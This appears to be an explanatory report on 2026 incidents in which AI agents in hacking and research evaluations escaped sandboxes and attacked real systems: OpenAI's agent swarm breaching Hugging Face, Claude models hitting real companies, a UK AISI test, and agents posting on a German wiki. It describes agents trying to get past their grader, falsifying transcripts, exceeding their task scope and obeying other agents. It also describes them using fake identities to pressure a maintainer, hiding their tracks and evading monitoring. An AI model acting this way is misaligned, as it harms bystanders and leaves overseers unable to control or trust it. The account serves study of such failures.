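# Have AI developers lost control of their systems, or failed to monitor them?

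## The warnings and the two ways of reading them

Loss of control over artificial intelligence means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it, though official definitions differ in detail. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted as early as 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to the Associated Press overview *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Agents are models that are connected to tools and can take many steps without a person approving each one. Soon afterwards Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and then Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. By September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning in public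 that people could lose control of AI. Critics replied that the companies had failed to restrain and monitor software they were running.

### The warnings of 2026

The first warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a short public letter from July with 1,171 signatures from employees of "frontier" companies, those that build the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted slightly fewer on 28 July, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They see a real risk that, if models take over the work of improving models, progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They give no date or probability. They ask the US government to support an international effort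 to develop ways to slow that work deliberately, because competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone.

The letter mentions no incident, although OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same month. The letter is therefore evidence of what many people who build agents think could happen, not of what agents have done.

Amodei's own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, is much more specific. It gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is the danger in the staff letter, which he says is now under way. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI helps to build the next generation of AI (usually called recursive self-improvement). The second is the break-in, in which a "swarm" of agents, many of them working together, attacked targets that were unrelated to their task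 and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed their own results for the group's, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader", the program that was scoring it. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

Amodei fears that in six to twelve months, a swarm of this kind might seize "the entire internet" and hold it through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

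The swarm Amodei has in mind is better at hacking than OpenAI's and about as misaligned. News reports condensed this. The Associated Press described a swarm that might take over the internet unless companies give more time to safeguards, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, shortens the deadline to half a year. Amodei's claim is about what a swarm could do, and it rests on two guesses, that hacking ability will keep growing at about its recent pace and that behaviour will not improve in the meantime. For the facts of the break-in, he links to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

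Security specialists disagree about the forecast, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, because the internet is a patchwork of different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to cost. An ordinary botnet runs almost free on hijacked machines, while a swarm of agents needs models and computing power that somebody has to supply and can cut off. This argument applies best to a criminal who rents a model. It is weaker when the agents already run on a developer's own machines, because the developer can cut them off only if somebody notices. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely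 used software providers. "The entire internet" is therefore the weakest part of Amodei's sentence, and a smaller disaster remains quite possible despite the objections.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar position at about the same time. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reports that by 11 September he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps alongside other companies. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned days before, accusing both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. Altman endorsed Amodei's call on 12 September and two days later set out his own position in a post, which Kanchwala quotes at length in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Altman names two ways in which AI could go catastrophically wrong: humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or one person or company could use an extraordinarily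 powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. In the passages Kanchwala quotes, he does not say when or how either might happen. He is more specific about procedure, saying that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large training run that it expects to make a model markedly more capable.

Altman and Amodei both say that pacing does not mean stopping, and both returned to the subject on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei announced that day that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

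### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI model to make the month's accounts balance. A chatbot would reply with advice, but an *AI agent* would open the invoices, enter the figures, compare the totals and try again, without the owner approving each step. The owner is the *operator*, who runs the agent and decides what it can access, what its instructions are and who monitors it. The company that trained the model is the *developer*. In most of the 2026 incidents, the same company was both developer and operator.

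Before trusting the agent with real books, the owner tries it on last year's, where the right answer is known. This is an *evaluation*, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators often switch off some safeguards to find out what a model would do without them. For example, the owner might lift the shop's rule against the agent making payments. Because that could go wrong, the owner runs the test on a copy of the books, on a computer with no connection to the bank or the internet. This closed environment is a *sandbox*, and it can have faults that its builder has not found.

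As the agent works, it produces a log of its actions. Most current models also write out their reasoning before they act, which is called a *chain of thought*. In the shop example, it might read, "The totals differ by £40. There is no receipt. An extra entry would make them agree." *Monitoring* means having people or software check the actions or the reasoning so that someone can step in. An owner who first opens the log a week later can find out what happened but can't prevent it.

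Now the agent invents a £40 expense, and the totals agree. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The name comes from training, in which the developer scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score measures only whether the books balance, invented entries are rewarded as much as true ones.

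*Misalignment*, the broader term, means that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. In this case, the owner wanted accurate accounts, but the model pursued matching totals. A single false entry is debatable evidence of a problem with the model itself, since a badly worded instruction could produce one. The evidence is much stronger if the model invents entries in task after task and words its log to hide them.

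One change makes the shop example resemble the events of 2026. The missing invoice is now on a supplier's computer, and the agent finds a fault in the sandbox, reaches the internet, breaks into the supplier's system and copies the invoice. Nobody told it to do this, though possibly no instruction prohibited it.

### Two readings of the same events

The important fact about the shop, on what can be called the independent-agency reading, is that the agent went after the invoice at all. No person chose the supplier as a target or wanted a burglary. The behaviour came from the model's training, so it will still be there after the owner fixes the sandbox, and a more capable model with the same tendency will get through better sandboxes. In its strongest form, the reading requires only that the system pursued ends nobody gave it, persistently and with some ingenuity, against its operator's instructions.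 It doesn't require the model to be conscious or to hate anyone.

This view is held mainly by AI safety researchers and the writers around them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, argued that METR's findings matched what such writers had long predicted, on more levels at once than he had thought possible. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology drew a similar lesson in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), warning that nobody knows what goals a model will eventually develop and that next time vague instructions might send a swarm against hospitals. The companies have often used this vocabulary too. Franzen notes that OpenAI described a separate episode, in which its agents left thousands of unauthorised posts on a programmers' wiki, as another example of misalignment.

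On the operator-failure reading, the owner's decisions and oversights explain the break-in. The owner lifted the payment rule, ran the test in a sandbox with a security hole and was not reading the log, and could have acted differently each time. Software that a developer has trained to make totals match will try to do so, and it was the operator's job to keep it away from the supplier. Explaining the break-in by the agent's character, on this view, leaves out what people controlled.

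Most of this camp are lawyers, technology-policy specialists and journalists. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, urge investigators to examine the design environment and management's decisions, and warn that an inquiry into model behaviour may end up making the company's defence for it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, rejects the idea that the Hugging Face breach shows AI going rogue, and argues that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* advises reporters to avoid language that makes machines sound human.

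Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, takes the operator-failure reading furthest, arguing that AI cannot think for itself or take independent actions, and that OpenAI's agents did things that were unexpected but not forbidden. Higgins's evidence for the second claim is thin. In the post it comes from, Altman mentioned a continuing review of agents' internet access "during training and evaluation", which he could have written whether a restriction failed or none existed. The operator-failure reading also doesn't need the first claim, because a company can be at fault for a bad sandbox whatever happened inside the model.

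Amodei's position falls between the two readings. In September he warned against dismissing the break-in as one company's failure, because similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. But companies may still be at fault even if many of them share the same failing. By November he was close to saying so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well anyone can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. If the theory is right, misalignment is itself a kind of operator failure that happens earlier,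 in training. Otherwise, a developer could do everything carefully and still end up with a model that breaks into the supplier's computer.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what caused the incidents, what they imply about future systems, and who should be held responsible for them.

The question of cause is about the past, and investigators can in principle settle it with the logs, the training history, the test settings, and records of who was watching and when. There may be more than one cause. The break-in at the supplier required both a model that tended to go after the invoice and a hole in the sandbox, and fixing either would have prevented it.

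Forecasts need different evidence from explanations of past incidents. Sabin objects to Amodei's extrapolation on the grounds that OpenAI's agents went rogue in a hacking test before release, with their safety classifiers (software filters that block dangerous activity) switched off. That is a good reason not to expect the same from a product whose filters are on, but little reason for calm about the next such test, when the model will be stronger and the company may well switch the filters off again. Someone can believe that carelessness explains everything that has happened so far and still find Amodei's forecast plausible because they expect companies to remain careless.

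Neither answer determines who is responsible. If a dog bites a visitor, its bad temper does not excuse the owner who left the gate open. Showing that an agent had no aims of its own does not prove its operator negligent either, because careful people also have accidents. Nguyen and colleagues object to "the agent went rogue" because listeners easily mistake this statement about cause for one about blame. "AI cannot go rogue" is misleadingly reassuring about the future, because a program with no aims could still do enormous damage if it were good enough at breaking into computers.

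Most of the incidents happened inside the companies, during training and testing, and not in products that customers were using. ABC News reported in mid-September that all the cases then under discussion, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, involved deliberately removing safeguards to test the limits of AI. Not all the models were secret prototypes. OpenAI's agents ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and the Associated Press story lists Claude Opus 4.7 among the models behind Anthropic's break-ins. But the companies were running the models for their own purposes, so careless instructions from customers can't be even partly to blame.

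In his September post, Altman touched on the same gap, saying that companies' earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with deploying finished models and much less with what happens during development. Many laws similarly begin to apply when a company offers a product or service. Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander to another company's experiment, not through a product it had bought.

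## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the company's systems, alerts and decisions, while the investigation by METR and Redwood Research uses transcripts to examine what the agents did and wrote. Together, they place the first sighting inside OpenAI almost eight weeks before the company understood what was happening.

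| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in a shared package store and reached the internet through it | An internal team saw the messaging and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | An alert went off; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | Found the administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the store, resumed testing |
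| 8–10 July | Got back online, set up a new message board, found Hugging Face credentials | Reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Reports no alert |
| 16–17 July | | Learned of Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert went off; staff began stopping the runs |
| 20–21 July | | Made the link, told Hugging Face, then told the public |

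### A test with one permitted method

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI ran the test without the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy of the store, which could go online to fetch packages.

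According to METR, the instructions clearly limited each agent to the flaw named in its task and claimed that the agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. METR does not mention any instruction about other companies' computers, but this rule excluded every route except the named flaw, and the agents discussed it at length.

Many of the tasks could not be solved by the permitted route, because the named flaw was real but nobody could use it to break in. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks have this problem, which was unintended. OpenAI counted differently and found 198 tasks, or 22%, for which none of its models had ever produced a correct answer. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was right, so a model could have passed an impossible task by some other method. The 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents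 discussed on their message board.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets for several days of work. It meant each agent to work alone.

### Signs in May, June and early July

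Agents had already created a message board in May, before the one in July. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not reach a protein database file it needed left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began to write their own. They could read and write the notes without hacking because OpenAI had given them a shared login to the store. By 26 May, partly through tips on the board, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the store.

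Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and instances of unauthorised internet access. In its report, OpenAI does not say what the team did about it. Training continued, so the model that later led the attack was trained while agents had a working message board and internet access. When OpenAI reviewed the records of one of that model's training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised messaging, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply during the run.

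On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. The next day, a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and linked it to agents that were using the store as an improvised message board and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, which came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

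Agents then sent so much traffic through the store that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigating on 5 July found an unauthorised user account and software that gave the agents lasting control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator access and brought a rebuilt copy online on 6 July. They also told JFrog about the flaw.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, says the rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July response were not aware of the board or of what the messaging between agents meant. An internal team had seen the board in May and responders had identified it in June, but this information did not reach those leaders. They dealt with a compromised server, and the agents' tendency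 to look for ways to communicate with one another remained.

### A new message board

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The earliest run in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and roughly three hours later an agent had reached an outside website.

Agents set up a small message board the next afternoon and the main one at about 23:00. The agent that founded the main board, and later called itself PHASEONE10841, had spent hours on a task before concluding that it was impossible because the program discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to use. It had noticed other agents' activity in the store, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

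By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, a small minority of the tens of thousands launched, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join if they had a harder task or did more reasoning.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. Submitting that flag would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would review their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They described an agent that had already seen its computed flag as "poisoned". OpenAI had never switched on this second check, but much of what the agents did over the next four days, including most of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past it.

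On the morning of 9 July, a second agent took over PHASEONE10841's notes and began to organise some of this work by assigning jobs to other agents. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It had other agents look for ways to replace the target software with an easier version, alter the transcripts or interfere with the scorer. None of these projects had produced a general method of cheating by 13 July.

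Several of the experiments required an agent to risk its own task. Early on 9 July, one agent described an odd crash after which its machine had restarted, and asked whether anyone could cause another. A second agent, with little budget left, said it would try and report back. It never reported back, and the other agents were warned on the board not to repeat the test. In a later experiment, the volunteer could go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning it could not recover its task if the test failed, and it decided to run the test.

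### Altered transcripts

As part of this effort, agents falsified transcripts, the step-by-step records of their actions. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 agents had made a transcript show something that had not happened. By 11 July, they could make a transcript show one command when they had run another. METR found clear cases in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%, and expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its search missed some. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed a particular word printed the agent's own test word instead.

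More agents were interested in the idea than acted on it. At least 20% of the agents wrote that they wanted to tamper with their transcripts in some way, or about half under a looser definition. METR found no agent that managed to rewrite the earlier part of its own transcript, which the "poisoned" agents needed to do. The agents also did not try to disguise their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too.

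Wherever METR saw an agent explain why it wanted to alter its transcript, the reason was to fool the automated scorer, never people. Agents often reasoned about getting round automated security checks at both companies. Signs that agents were hiding from humans were rare and mostly concerned Hugging Face. One agent, for example, submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics.

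OpenAI agrees that the scorer was the target, but writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's commands affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both can be right only if the graders and monitors read a different record. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document explains the discrepancy.

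### Inside Hugging Face

On 8 July agents were already trying to fetch material related to their tasks from Hugging Face and asking for it on the board. METR traces the search for a login to the agent PHASEONE10841, which on 9 July noticed a restricted Hugging Face dataset containing another model's attempts at a similar hacking test and asked the board whether anyone had credentials. The same morning agents broke into a sandbox run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they later used it as their base for the attack. On 10 July an agent found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, 14 of them by OpenAI's count, exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

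Early on 11 July the same agent extracted internal secrets from a Hugging Face server, and in the afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, according to METR.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions.

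The agents' aims are less certain than what they took. METR had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labelled 97 as interested in how the scorer worked, and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. OpenAI said publicly in July that the models were after test solutions, and its August report still emphasises agents looking for answers online. The two motives overlap, since another agent's record could contain both an answer and clues about the scorer.

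Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted the same problem but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test, though the search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

Other agents' messages could override such doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because the user had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated a message from an unfamiliar agent as an order. Investigating this was outside METR's remit. It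 is a separate question whether any of the agents' reasoning amounts to an aim of their own.

A few agents refused to take part. One wrote, "Current board shows people gaining HF worker RCE, clearly unethical. We won't." ("RCE" means running commands on someone else's machine.) Even some of the agents that were breaking into things observed limits. One asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed.

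No agent alerted a human. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that had considered doing so and found between three and six, none of which tried. Some wrote that reporting was not their task. Others wrote that they had no way to report, but did not look for one.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but does not know. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

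### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know whose system it was, and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted that it had not determined which model was behind the agents. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the intrusion as one of the first documented attacks by an AI agent, but still did not name the agent's owner.

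By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they stole the key that the package store used to sign administrator passes, and they left material from the theft in the store. On 19 July agents in another run, using a different unreleased model, found this material and again gained administrator access.

Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems came after a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a machine in the company's research cluster during that time.

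Responders discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found its credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident in a public post on 21 July. The post credits OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, which is true of the alert on 19 July, but neither the post nor its updates of 28 and 29 July mention the sighting in May or the advice in June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions about the incident at a press round table on 23 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date.

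The technical report published in August says that, with hindsight, some of the missed signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter account published the same day says they "should have".

### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first message board in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July. METR saw only one transcript from before the store's rebuild on 6 July. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The account of what OpenAI's staff saw and advised before the attack therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The company writes that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to validate its key findings.

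The transcripts METR had for its first two visits to OpenAI's offices contained about 30% of the relevant activity within those dates. After METR asked for more, OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit. METR estimates that the final collection captures a bit over 90% of what agents did on the main board in that period.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. It limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many others appear only in paraphrase, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it negotiated the text with future investigations in mind and did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate. METR could not test the main model because OpenAI had restricted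 access to it after the incident.

The most serious limitation is that METR's staff read only a small part of the evidence themselves. They had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with mistakes that METR sometimes took a while to catch. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One of them summarised the disguised change to Hugging Face's code without saying explicitly that it was deceptive. When METR had another agent review the case, that agent replied that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

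METR noticed no deliberate lies by these readers but is not confident that it would have noticed any. Its finding about the size of the message board is still fairly secure, because METR had the messages and could trace almost all of a random sample to the agents that wrote them. Its findings about motives are less secure. The reassuring findings that something did not happen, such as the lack of serious attempts to deceive people, are the least secure, because a reader that missed such an attempt would have produced the same result.

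## Other incidents and how they differ

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own test records. The next day it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April. By the end of September, a British government institute, a group of independent researchers and OpenAI had reported further cases. The agents' conduct looks similar across these cases, but their operators had given them very different instructions and permissions.

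### Anthropic's test that was not sealed off

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude got into real companies' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, with the flag hidden on a fictional company's machine. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it set no limits on where the models could look. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environments. Anthropic had also left off the filters and monitoring it uses in its products, though the models had their safety training.

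Three models were involved. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it attacked that company, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Early on, it reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them. Opening an account took considerable effort, including several failed attempts to get money for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour, and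 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

The third model, an internal research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers all this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and found no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. It writes that the models that recognised a real system kept going because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But it reports such reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. About the other two, it says only that the model recognised the company as real and did not stop. Outsiders could not check those runs in July, because the one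 transcript Anthropic had promised to release soon was from the Mythos 5 attack. The company was also discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. Anthropic deserves credit for blaming its own procedures, but this explanation also does less harm to the reputation of the models it sells than a failure of alignment would.

The break-ins went unnoticed for up to three months. Two of the three victims had not detected anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. Anthropic concedes that checking the network connections before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were part of the exercise.

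### Invented identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and AISI switched off the developers' filters to see the most the models could do. Across ten of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations 19 times.

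In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project, to which anyone can propose changes. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

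This went on from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no system for watching the test itself as it ran.

AISI had given the agents no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid doing so. According to a summary by Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, the technical report lists five possible causes, one of which is that the agents had no explicit instructions about what they were forbidden to do online. AISI writes that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A mistake in the prompt also led agents in a number of runs to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its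 intended scope, which resembles the impossible tasks in the Hugging Face case. But AISI says that agents in some other runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

AISI cannot say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and calls its evidence so far mixed. This matters for the charge of deception, because inventing a colleague to fool the maintainer and then covering its tracks were moves in a game if the agent thought it was in a simulation. If it knew the maintainer was real, it was manipulating a person, which its operator had never asked it to do.

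In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the case an example of "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. Out-Law mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt for the developers' new tools. That is hard to believe of AISI's case, because AISI has no tool to sell and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

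### The German wiki

In the next case, OpenAI had given agents timed research tasks on the web rather than a hacking test, in an environment that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, 2026). The agents found that the restriction failed on some very old wiki software. They settled on DSEWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

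The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives a timeline from the Nightingale Collective, the group of researchers who uncovered the episode. Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DSEWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up what looked like spam. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. On 19 June they detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began saving copies under names at the end of the alphabet. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, somebody at the company knew about the activity in June, but it could also have stopped because a training run finished.

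Most accounts agree that the agents left one another answers so that they could finish their tasks within a time limit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages signed with 3,700 self-chosen names, some of which suggested getting round the sandbox, attacking the wiki or impersonating its moderators. It does not report that any agent actually posed as a moderator. In a letter to Altman, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) described the newly revealed activity as a "campaign to evade its safeguards and monitoring". "Campaign" suggests that the agents shared the purpose of escaping supervision, whereas sharing answers to meet a time limit is a more ordinary motive. The saved copies are still striking because they show the agents adapting to keep their work going while a person tried to undo it.

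OpenAI had not disclosed the episode when it became public on 4 September. The researchers told Reuters they had found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. On 5 September it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that researchers had traced the company's agents to more sites by 9 September.

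### Government databases

In the week of June when the wiki traffic peaked, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

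OpenAI later told the Australian authorities that the model had found a way to make the portal's server follow its instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information.

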